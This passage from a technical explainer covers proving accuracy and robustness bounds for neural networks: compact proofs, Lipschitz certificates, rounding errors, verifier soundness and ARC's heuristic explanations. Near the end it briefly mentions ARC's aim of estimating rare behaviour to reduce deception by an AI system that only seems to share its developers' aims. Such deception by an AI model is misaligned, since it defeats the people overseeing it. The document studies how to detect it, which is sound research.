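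The bound is the same for every a, b and c, so computing it takes one pass over the neurons once their phases and weights are known. Running the hidden layer on every input pair would take about 228 million multiplications (3,481 × 512 × 128), while one pass over a 512 × 128 weight matrix takes about 65,000 operations. Wu and colleagues describe the result as bounding model error in linear time. That holds for the integration step, but Yip and colleagues leave it to future work to describe the whole network in a form that a program could check in time linear in the number of parameters.

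### From integration error to accuracy

Each of Yip and colleagues' bounds in the table covers the error at one frequency in the absolute-value half of the hidden layer's contribution to the logits. The bounds leave out the linear half, the weaker frequencies in each neuron, the biases and the connection that carries the inputs past the hidden layer, so they don't bound the network's accuracy. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* groups this work with the S5 results as non-vacuous proofs, but only the S5 results are proofs about accuracy.

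Even if the omitted parts were zero, the bounds in the table would be too large for the doubled test. They add up to 1.86 over the four frequencies, so with equal weights a pair with a = b would need a margin above 3.72, but its margin is 2.82. The test also fails on all other pairs, whatever the weights of the four frequencies, because the lead over the answer 3 away or the answer 19 away is always too small.

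Comparing the correct answer with each wrong answer separately gives a better result. Two answers that are close in angle have nearly equal output weights, so most of the integration error cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other. If their angles differ by δ at some frequency, the correct answer's lead there is (8/3) · sin²(δ/2), and the error in that lead is at most 2|sin(δ/2)| times the bound in the table. Both the lead and the error bound are also multiplied by |cos((x − y)/2)|. With equal weights and a = b, the lead over the answer 19 away is 2.82 and its error is at most 1.81. The lead over every other wrong answer also exceeds its error bound. When a and b differ by 27, the tightest comparison is with the answer 3 away, where the lead of 0.58 narrowly exceeds the error bound of 0.54.

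These integration bounds could therefore support an accuracy certificate, but only when combined with a bound on everything they omit. Yip and colleagues suggest writing each weight matrix as an explained part plus noise and bounding the noise's effect on the logits, much as Lemma G.1 does for group multiplication.

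## Perturbed inputs, compressed networks and rounded arithmetic

The margin tests compare two lists of logits, and the proofs hold wherever the lists come from. In the work on group multiplication, an idealised model produces one list and the trained network produces the other. The lists could also come from one network run on two slightly different inputs, from a network and its compressed copy, or from an exact calculation and a computer's rounded version of it.

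### Small changes to an input

Suppose a classifier classifies an image correctly, and someone then alters the pixels by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by some distance moves the logit vector by at most L times that distance. The alteration therefore moves the logit vector by at most Lε.

No single logit can move by more than Lε, so the doubled test would certify the altered image if the margin exceeded 2Lε. This is stricter than necessary, because two logits can't both move by the full amount. If the correct logit falls by s and a wrong one rises by t, then s² + t² is at most (Lε)². Under that limit, s + t is largest when both equal Lε/√2, which gives a total of √2·Lε. The classifier therefore keeps its answer whenever

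margin > √2 · L · ε.

With a margin of 4 and L = 10, no input perturbation with norm below 4/(10√2) ≈ 0.28 can change the predicted class. The doubled test would guarantee this only for norms below 4/(2 × 10) = 0.2.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved a form of this condition that accepts equality, and so allows a tie. They calculate L by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers. For ReLU the constant is 1, and for a linear layer it is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. Biases have no effect, because they cancel when one output is subtracted from another. The usual way to compute a spectral norm approaches it from below, so Tsuzuku and colleagues add an error term that makes the estimate an upper bound with high probability. With 128 random starting vectors, the chance of failure is below 10⁻¹², so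 the certificates are extremely reliable but not strictly proofs.

The product of the layers' constants can be far too large. On an ordinary image classifier, it was about 40 times the steepest slope that Tsuzuku and colleagues could find. They therefore train networks to have large margins relative to L by adding √2·cL to the logit of every wrong answer during training, where c is the radius they want to protect. Reducing the loss then requires a margin of that size. On the same architecture, this training reduced the ratio from about 40 to 1.4 and raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. For comparison, an attack needed a median alteration of 0.97 to fool the ordinary network.

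In their experiments, Tsuzuku and colleagues use a tighter test, which compares the correct answer with each wrong answer separately. For each pair, the test multiplies the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer by the length of the difference between the two answers' output weights. It is never worse than the √2 test when L is a product over layers, and it is much better when the two answers have similar output weights.

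### Robust certified accuracy

Robust certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and provably classifies the same way after any alteration up to ε. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports it for networks trained to be robust. Treating the arithmetic as exact, he certifies 95.40% of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3, for a network with an ordinary accuracy of 98.40%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figure is 35.95% at ε = 0.141, against an ordinary accuracy of 57.74%.

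The CIFAR-10 figure is low partly because the network isn't robust. Attacks changed its prediction on at least 33.4% of the test images, while the certifier proved the prediction stable on 46.12%. The remaining 20.5% are undecided, which Murray takes as a sign that the Lipschitz bound is loose.

Robust certified accuracy counts only the test points where a network's answer is both provably stable and correct, because a stable answer can still be wrong. On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, Murray's network gives a provably stable answer on 82.88% of the test points, a correct answer on 71.91%, and an answer that is both on 62.69%.

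The certified accuracy of an S5 network covers all 14,400 possible inputs, so there are no new inputs on which the network might do worse. The MNIST guarantee is limited to 10,000 particular images and a small ball of alterations around each. A new handwritten digit will usually lie outside all of those balls, since two people's digits tend to differ by much more than 0.3. For new digits from the same source, 95.40% is therefore only an estimate, with a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points either way.

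### Rounding the inputs

Rounding the inputs can turn a continuous input space into a finite one. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, do this for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Jia and Rinard add a preprocessing step that replaces each number with the nearest value on a short list. There are 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and 4 for each speed, so the network can receive only 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 different inputs.

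A brute-force check of all the rounded inputs took 0.384 seconds on a single processor core for a network with five hidden layers of 50 units, and 0.866 seconds for one with seven layers of 100. One pass over the inputs can check any number of safety properties. The property that Jia and Rinard tested covers only 60 of the rounded inputs, and checking those took 0.002 seconds. ReluVal, a general-purpose verifier, took 171 seconds to check the same property on the larger network without rounding.

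The pass also gives an exact accuracy. The networks are meant to reproduce a large lookup table, and the larger network recommended the same action as the table for 98.54% of the entries. As with S5, this figure covers a complete finite set, but it weights all entries equally, regardless of how often aircraft encounter each situation.

The guarantee applies to the network with the rounding step, so that step must remain when the network is used. Jia and Rinard chose lists that contain all the values in the original table. Rounding added about 2% to the running time. The method works only when there are few possible inputs. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, even though the pixels are already rounded.

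### Compressed networks

Engineers compress a network by quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits) or pruning (deleting weights or whole units). If the full network is the reference in the doubled test, the share of inputs that pass is a lower bound on the compressed copy's accuracy.

For networks with one hidden layer, Lemma G.1 bounds the deviation between the two. Suppose a network has 128 hidden units and someone rounds all its weights and biases to the nearest multiple of 0.01. No weight moves by more than 0.005, so a list of 128 weights moves by at most 0.005 × √128 = 0.057. Suppose also that before rounding, the longest lists for x, y and z have lengths 3, 2.5 and 4. No logit can then change by more than

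0.057 × 5.5 + 4.057 × 0.113 + 0.005 = 0.78.

The compressed copy is right on every pair where the full network is right with a logit margin above 1.56. Storing one more bit per weight halves the rounding step and roughly halves the required margin.

Pruning a hidden unit subtracts its non-negative output, multiplied by its output weight for each answer, from that answer's logit. If the unit's output never exceeds 1.5 and its output weights range from −0.2 to 0.3, deleting it changes the difference between any two logits by at most 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so a margin above 0.75 is enough to preserve the answer. The doubled test would require a margin above 2 × 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.9. If the largest contributions of x and y to a unit's input add up to zero or less, the unit is never active and deleting it changes nothing.

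This comparison saves no work if the full network's margins come from running it on every input, since running the compressed copy on those inputs would take no longer. It is useful when the margins come from a long proof, or when there are too many inputs to enumerate, such as all the small alterations of an image. One proof about the full network can then be reused for several compressed copies, each of which needs only its own deviation bound. Differential tools such as ReluDiff and SimCert can give much tighter deviation bounds than Lemma G.1.

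*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying a quantised network directly is PSPACE-hard for properties stated in terms of bits, which means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The corresponding problem for networks without quantisation is NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier. A margin test avoids the exact problem but leaves some inputs undecided.

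### The rounding error of a dot product

Even a network stored at full precision rounds the results of its arithmetic when it runs. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so each addition or multiplication can introduce a relative error of up to u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of dot products, which multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results.

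In a dot product of n terms, each term goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions. Rounding therefore multiplies it by at most n factors, each between 1 − u and 1 + u. The computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

γₙ · Σⱼ |wⱼhⱼ|, where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

For 128 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, γₙ is about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. The bound holds for any order of addition if no number overflows. Numbers extremely close to zero add an error that is usually negligible.

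The error is relative to the sum of the products' absolute values, which can be far larger than the result. If the products add up to 1 but their absolute values add up to 10,000, the error can be as large as 0.076.

A margin test can include rounding by adding a bound on the rounding error to the deviation. Suppose a network's hidden-layer vector has Euclidean length 3 on some pair, and its longest vector of output weights has length 4.2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the products in any logit's dot product add up to at most 12.6, so rounding in the dot product can change a logit by at most 12.6 × 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.0001. The required margin rises by twice this, about 0.0002, which is tiny compared with the deviation of 1.35 in the earlier worked example.

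The same calculation in 16-bit arithmetic, a common form of compression, has u = 2⁻¹¹ and γ₁₂₈ of about 0.064. A logit could then be wrong by 0.8, and the required margin would increase by 1.6. Murray's certifier includes rounding in its bounds, and at 16 bits it certified no inputs on any of his models because the worst-case error was too large for the test to pass. The models may still work at 16 bits.

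### Real numbers in the proof, rounded numbers in the program

Both the network and the verifier use rounded arithmetic, so rounding can introduce errors into a proof of accuracy in two places. Gross and colleagues give each its own error term. The first, ε (here unrelated to the size of an input change), limits the difference between the bound their program computes and the one it would compute with real numbers. The second, ε′, limits the difference between the accuracy of the network as it runs and that of the ideal network with the same weights. If the program outputs b, the accuracy of the running network is at least b − ε − ε′. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can supply both terms.

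Rounding changes accuracy only when it switches an input between right and wrong, which it can do only where the margin is close to zero. A small error in the logits therefore doesn't guarantee a small ε′ unless we also bound the number of nearly tied inputs. A margin test that includes rounding in the deviation bounds that number automatically, since nearly tied inputs fail the test.

Wu and colleagues define a verifier as an idealised computing machine and, in a footnote, set aside errors from finite precision. If their trained networks have weights of roughly the size in the example above, rounding in the network could affect only pairs that pass by less than about 0.0002. Probably few pairs pass by so little, because a network's deviations vary from pair to pair by much more than that. Rounding also affects the verifier's own checks. In floating-point arithmetic, a program can confirm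 only to within some tolerance that the group permutes a set of vectors, and a complete proof would have to include the effect of that tolerance on the logits.

Running the real program on every input avoids most of these problems, as Jia and Rinard point out. But their method is exact only if the check uses the same implementation as the aircraft, or an accurate simulation of it. They measured their timings on a workstation that processed the inputs in batches, and batch size can change the order in which a computer adds numbers.

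### Attacks on verifiers that ignore rounding

The order of additions matters because rounded addition isn't associative. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, which requires a verifier to correctly bound the output of the ideal network, from practical soundness, which requires correct bounds on every output that the deployed program can produce.

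Szász and colleagues built digit-recognition networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. They ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on such networks. A practically sound verifier would not have certified these networks, but all ten configurations failed the precision test and the hardest of three ordering tests. In that hardest case, none of the eight environments the group tried triggered the bad behaviour, though others could. Exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't have helped, because the verifier would still have been analysing the ideal network.

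The dot-product bound covers changes in summation order. In the three-term sum above, the absolute values add up to about 2²⁵ and γ₃ is about 3 × 2⁻²⁴, so the bound allows an error of about 6, while the true error is 1. A network that relied on such a sum would therefore get a large deviation and fail the margin test. But the bound must use the precision of the network's arithmetic, because a verifier that assumed 64-bit arithmetic would get a much smaller bound.

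Murray found that the slack in Lipschitz certificates is not always enough to absorb rounding errors. The failures he found on ordinarily trained networks matter little in practice, because they occurred only at radii from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. He found none for test images at the standard radii. He then altered the weights of the MNIST network so that it gave nearly the same answers but had rounding errors about a million times larger. Its accuracy was still 98.33%. A certifier that assumed real arithmetic accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, and for 24 of these Murray found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. On an altered CIFAR-10 network, he found 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

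### Certifying the rounded network

When a network rounds, two almost identical inputs can have outputs that differ by a fixed jump, so no Lipschitz constant, however large, bounds the change. Murray instead keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the ideal network and accounts for rounding separately. Murray starts with the margin that the program computed on the original input and subtracts a rounding error to account for its difference from the exact margin. The next steps subtract Lε to cover any altered input, and a second rounding error to account for what the program would compute on that input. The program's answer is safe if the result is positive for every wrong answer. Here L directly bounds the change in the margin over one wrong answer, so there is no factor of √2.

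Murray's results table gives the robust certified accuracy of six networks in 32-bit arithmetic. In the version with measurements, the certifier also runs each test input through the network in 64-bit arithmetic, whose rounding error is negligible. The 64-bit run shows the actual 32-bit error on that input and gives tighter limits on the numbers inside the network.

| Test set | Radius ε | Accuracy | Certified, rounding ignored | Certified, rounding included | Certified, with 64-bit measurements |
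|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 98.40% | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 89.10% | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.141 | 57.74% | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 71.91% | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST (62 characters) | 0.3 | 83.07% | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST (47 characters) | 0.3 | 83.59% | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

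Including the rounding lowers certified accuracy by less than four percentage points on every test set except CIFAR-10, where the drop is 19 points. The bound on the rounding error grows with the size of the whole input, while Lε grows only with the size of the permitted alteration. CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times the size of the permitted alteration, compared with 35 times for the 62-character set, so rounding takes up far more of the margin on CIFAR-10. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the network for the 62-character set has the same architecture and loses less than one point. Using the measurements recovers over half of the CIFAR-10 drop, which suggests that much of it comes from pessimistic bounds.

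### Machine-checked certifiers

A programming mistake can also make a certifier unsound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found several faults in an earlier Lipschitz certifier. One made it compute Lipschitz constants that were far too small for certain networks. On a network not trained for robustness, the certifier reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58, yet they found successful attacks within that radius on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. Another fault made it certify any output whose logits were all equal.

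Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. Here the specification is the definition of robustness, which is that no input within ε of the original has a different answer. The certifier represents numbers as exact fractions, so its own arithmetic introduces no unaccounted-for error. It also replaces the usual estimate of each spectral norm with a method that approaches the true value from above, which removes the small chance of failure in the approach of Tsuzuku and colleagues. The drawback is that computing the norms for the CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours.

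The proof still assumes that the network itself runs in real arithmetic, and Murray's altered networks misled this certifier. Murray's own certifier accounts for the network's rounding. It computes the CIFAR-10 norms in 19.5 seconds, mostly in 64-bit arithmetic, and adds a bound on the rounding error. He checked the mathematics in Rocq, a proof assistant, taking some standard facts about spectral norms as axioms. However, no proof covers the program that issues the certificates, which is about 2,000 lines of Python. He tested it against the Dafny certifier's outputs and leaves a fully verified version to future work.

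## Why the bounds weaken in deeper networks

The networks trained on S5 have a single hidden layer, so an error in that layer passes directly to the logits. In a deeper network, each layer's error becomes part of the next layer's input, and the next layer may magnify it. A worst-case bound must allow for this magnification at every layer, so the bound on the deviation can grow exponentially with depth even if the true deviation stays small.

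### How errors compound

Suppose the idealised model replaces each layer F of the original network with a simpler layer G. Let h be the original network's internal values before some layer, and let h̃ be the idealised model's values at the same point. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two models after that layer satisfies

‖F(h) − G(h̃)‖ ≤ ‖F(h) − F(h̃)‖ + ‖F(h̃) − G(h̃)‖.

The first term on the right is the effect of the earlier error. It is at most L times that error, where L is the layer's Lipschitz constant. The second term is the new error from replacing F with G. If the earlier error is at most e and the new error is always at most δ, then the error after this layer is at most L·e + δ.

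With δ = 0.01 and L = 3, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, then 0.04, 0.13, 0.40, 1.21 and, after six layers, 3.64. If this limits the change in each logit, the margin must exceed 7.28 to pass the doubled test. After twelve layers the bound is about 2,657. Making each layer's new error ten times smaller only allows about two more layers before the bound reaches the same size.

Depth weakens the bound only slowly if the layers don't magnify errors. With L = 1 the bound after six layers is 0.06, and with L = 0.9 it stays below 0.1 for any number of layers. But a network often has to turn small differences between inputs into clear differences between logits, and a layer that magnifies those differences can also magnify errors.

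The true error may be far below the bound because L measures only the most that the layer can stretch a vector. A wide, square layer of independent random weights stretches a typical vector by about half that much. If L is 3, an error in an unrelated direction is therefore multiplied by about 1.5 at each layer. Errors from different layers also tend to point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. With both effects, the total error after six layers would be about 0.10, compared with the bound of 3.64. To prove the smaller figure for a particular network, a verifier would have to show that the errors don't line up with the most-stretched directions on any of the inputs.

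### Four matrices in one attention layer

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in the one-layer transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. Its attention layer gives each number in the list a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and copies mainly the number with the largest weight. Apart from small effects of position, the score depends only on the number itself and the last number in the list, so all possible scores fit in a 64 × 64 table. The network stores this table as a product of four smaller matrices.

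In the network that Gross and colleagues study most closely, the table's largest singular value (the strength of its main pattern) is about 7,440 and the second largest is under 15, so approximating the table by its main pattern alone leaves only a small error. In that pattern, scores hardly depend on the last number in the list and rise by about 7 with each step up in the number being scored.

But computing the whole table takes the matrix multiplications that a shorter proof is meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues therefore also removed the strongest patterns from each of the four matrices separately. The remainders look like noise, and their product is a matrix of errors in the scores. Only differences between scores affect the attention weights, so the verifier needs to bound the largest difference between two errors in the same row. The true value is 1.85, about a quarter of the score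 difference between neighbouring numbers. The table shows how much larger the bound is when the verifier does less multiplication.

| Method | Bound on the largest difference | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders and read off the answer | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply three, then use row differences for the fourth | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply all four, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
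| Multiply the largest singular values of the four remainders | 43 | 6 |
| Use row differences for each matrix in turn | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four remainders | 2,732 | about 400 |

The row-difference method multiplies the absolute value of each entry in a row by the spread of the matching row in the next matrix, and adds the results. For example, multiplying the row (1, −1) by a matrix whose two rows are both (0, 3) gives (0, 0), whose spread is 0. The method gives 1 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 6 because it ignores the minus sign. Applying the method to each matrix in turn discards the signs at every multiplication.

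A Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is quick to compute, and for a single matrix here it is only about three times the largest singular value. Multiplied across four matrices, that factor grows to about 60. The resulting bound of 2,732 is several times the range of scores in the table.

Using row differences for every matrix, instead of multiplying three of them first, lowered the average accuracy bound over the 151 networks from 67.5% to 31.6%. Also simplifying the direct path, which carries the last number past the attention layer, lowered it to 28.3%. That is still well above the 6.1% that a network would achieve by always answering 63, although Gross and colleagues call the result of approximating the matrices separately "trivial". When they used only singular values to bound the direct path's error, the bound was vacuous, and the proof covered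 about 57 of the 16.8 million lists.

On a network this small, approximating the matrices separately saves little computation. All these programs take roughly 2²¹ to 2²² operations, partly because they still multiply out the matrices that copy the chosen number. The approach would save more on larger networks, because the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows faster than the number of weights.

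The experiment shows errors compounding over four matrices in one layer, so extending the result to many layers is an extrapolation. Gross and colleagues speculate that errors will also compound across layers, and their conference slides list suppressing the exponential growth with depth as an open problem.

### Is there a short reason why errors cancel?

A proof that skips the multiplication can still give a tight bound only if it includes a shorter argument that the errors cancel, and sometimes there is one. Several of the programs need the minimum of a sum f(x, y) + g(y, z), but minimising over all three variables together takes too long. Minimising f and g separately is faster, but y can then take different values in f and g. If f is k(y) plus something small, g is −k(y) plus something small, and k ranges from 0 to 10, the true minimum is near 0 but the separate minima add up to about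 −10.

The solution is to average f over x, add that average to g, and minimise the remainder of f separately. This restores the cancellation if f varies little with x. It raised one program's average accuracy bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. The improvement came from knowing which variables mattered for each part of the network.

Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the four remainders. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up. Most long strings of random digits have no description much shorter than the string itself, and the same may be true of the noise in a network's weights. One can prove that products of random matrices usually have small entries, but a particular trained network could be an exception, and ruling that out may take as much work as multiplying its matrices.

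The noise in the trained network also wasn't entirely random. Its noise bound was about four standard deviations worse than the bound for random matrices with similar statistics. The researchers suggest this is because most random lists have a large maximum, so training puts more pressure on the network to get large numbers right.

Gross and colleagues treat how hard it is to shorten a proof as a measure of missing understanding. The parts they couldn't shorten seem to be those they couldn't explain, including how the network copies numbers and how three of the attention matrices combine. Networks whose score tables were closer to a single pattern also tended to have tighter bounds, even when the proofs were equally long. In one group of proofs, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

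The paper's numerical measure of understanding counts the free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's structural assumptions are correct. The count is about 2¹² for both the program that certifies 67.5% accuracy and the one that certifies 31.6%, so it doesn't capture the problem with the four matrices or whatever explains why the errors cancel.

The argument that a bound is weak because we don't understand the network well enough is convincing when there is a pattern nobody has found. If there is no pattern, even someone who fully understood the network would get a weak bound.

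### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund the work on compact proofs, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to allow for every way in which parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Proving that such interactions don't matter often means proving a lack of structure, which is hard even in ordinary mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although there is no known reason to doubt it.

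ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which gives a best estimate based on the structure identified so far and assumes there is no other relevant structure. If someone later finds more, the estimate changes. Suppose a margin contains 100 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total error of 1. A heuristic explanation can treat the signs as independent coin tosses, which gives a typical total of about 0.1.

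When interpretability researchers find that one curve-detecting neuron strengthens another, they usually assume that no third neuron cancels the effect unless they have seen evidence of one, but a proof would have to check for such a neuron.

ARC tested the approach on the same transformer that finds the largest number. Its explanation roughly follows a proof that certifies an average accuracy of 95.3%, but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower bounds. This is encouraging, but the network is small enough to check by brute force, and the approach would be most useful on networks that can't be checked that way.

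### Surprise accounting

Without a proof, there has to be some other way to decide whether one explanation is better than another. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures in bits how unexpected a fact is. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly guessing a coin toss has a surprise of one bit. The total for an explanation has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation.

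The first part is like the length of a proof, and the second is like the looseness of its bound. Both are measured in bits, so they can be added, whereas compact proofs have no set rule for how much extra computation a tighter bound is worth.

ARC's example is a circuit that takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" on all 256 combinations. A final OR gate combines the results of the circuit's two halves.

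| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR, not AND | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND gate in one half matches an OR gate in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so knowing the final gate reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves barely more than that. But it also makes the last pattern useful, because the two patterns together show that one half always computes the opposite of the other. For any input, one half outputs "true", so the final OR gate does too.

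The best explanation in this example is also a proof, but the method doesn't require a proof. If a circuit scrambled its inputs like a cryptographic hash function, the best available explanation might be that its output looks random. If a network had only memorised a list of facts, a lookup table could be the best explanation of its answers.

The example starts from a fact that someone has already checked on every input, but for a large network, we often don't know the fact of interest, such as whether the network ever behaves dangerously. ARC suggests starting with something that sampling can establish, such as the network's average loss or the absence of failures in a million trials. Researchers would then look for the explanation with the least total surprise and use it to estimate the probability of behaviour too rare to appear in the sample.

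### What an estimate gives up

A heuristic estimate can be higher than the true accuracy. In the example with 100 errors, suppose the margin would be 0.5 without them. If the signs are independent, the chance that the errors add up to −0.5 or less is under one in a million. But suppose the signs are all positive on half the inputs and all negative on the other half. Each error on its own is still equally likely to be positive or negative, but the network now fails on half its inputs. Accounting for the correlation would correct the estimate, but there is no guarantee that anyone will notice it.

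This also changes how far we can trust an explanation from someone else. A misleading explanation can't make a sound verifier overstate the accuracy, but someone could make a heuristic method overstate it by describing the structure that makes errors cancel and omitting the structure that makes them add up.

For ordinary accuracy, random sampling is often better than a proof because it has a known confidence level and needs no explanation. Heuristic methods are more useful for events that are too rare to sample. An event with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in 10,000 random trials, but it could still matter if the network runs billions of times or if an attacker looks for it.

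ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* studies a simple version of this problem: estimating how often a transformer gives its highest logit to one particular token (a word or part of a word). It compares methods based on importance sampling, which draw the relevant inputs more often and then correct for the oversampling, with methods that extrapolate from the network's internal values. ARC hopes that such estimates could help reduce worst-case behaviour, including deception by an AI system that only appears to share its developers' aims. The estimates would not rule that behaviour out as a proof could.

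### Bounds on typical inputs

A verifier can also avoid some worst cases and still prove a bound on accuracy, by certifying a set of typical inputs and proving that all other inputs are rare. Suppose the inputs are sequences of 100 fair coin tosses, and a network is provably right whenever a sequence has between 35 and 65 heads. There are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, far too many to check. But by the Chernoff bound, a standard result, at most 1.1% of them fall outside this range, so the network's accuracy is at least 98.9%. The true share outside the range is about 0.18%, so the bound is somewhat loose but still useful.

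The transformer that finds the largest number has a similar weakness on unusual lists. It typically gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In a list of one 63 and nineteen 62s, the 62s together would get about 5.5 times as much attention as the 63, so the network could wrongly answer 62. Such lists almost never occur at random, so a proof can count them as failures and lose very little accuracy.

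We can bound the share of failures by fixing the last number in the list, the largest number M, and a wrong answer k. The network can give k a higher logit than M only if a sum S is positive. Each position in the list contributes one term, sᵢ, which is the attention to that position multiplied by how much copying its number raises k's logit relative to M's, with an allowance for the effect of position. The attention weights don't need to add up to 1, because dividing them all by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of S.

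Each term depends on only one of the remaining numbers, and in a random list these are independent once the positions of M are also fixed. For any λ > 0, therefore,

P(S > 0) ≤ E[e^(λS)] = E[e^(λs₁)] × E[e^(λs₂)] × …

The inequality holds because e^(λS) is never negative and is greater than 1 whenever S is positive. Every value of λ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for one that gives a low bound. It then adds the bounds for all the wrong answers and combines the results for each possible M and last number. Each factor in the product is an average over at most 64 numbers, so the verifier never has to go through all the lists. The method works best on long lists, since on short ones it is easier to enumerate the failures directly.

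This method addresses the number of inputs, but not errors that compound across layers. It also relies on the transformer having only one layer, because in a second attention layer each term could depend on many numbers in the list. The terms would then no longer be independent, and the expectation would not split into a product.

### Attempts to scale up

The accuracy proofs for S5 and for finding the largest number concern networks with one layer of attention or one hidden layer. Larger language models add the difficulty of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. In 2025, researchers working on compact proofs still described getting non-vacuous bounds for much larger models with this kind of noise as an open problem.

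Gross and colleagues list heuristic arguments, sampling and fine-tuning as possible remedies for compounding errors. They also suggest induction heads as a test case for the exponential growth with depth. Induction heads are attention mechanisms, usually involving two layers, that continue a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next.

Fine-tuning would train the network further to match its explanation, reducing the noise instead of trying to prove it harmless. Louis Jaburi, Gross and two colleagues announced a paper on this approach in 2025. Two earlier results suggest fine-tuning could work. Replacing the weights of the S5 networks with their idealised versions lowered the loss on every network that fit the explanation, and training image classifiers for large margins relative to their Lipschitz constants made their robustness bounds much tighter.

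The certificate would then apply only to the fine-tuned network, which might behave differently from the original. The difference matters little if the explanation covers nearly everything the network does, as it did for many of the S5 networks. If the explanation covers only a small part of a language model's behaviour, training away the rest could remove abilities that the model's users need.

The slides also propose automating the search for explanations and the writing of formal proofs. This could save people much of the work of turning an explanation into a verifier. Automation could also find short arguments that people have missed, but it can't produce a compact proof of a tight bound if no such proof exists.
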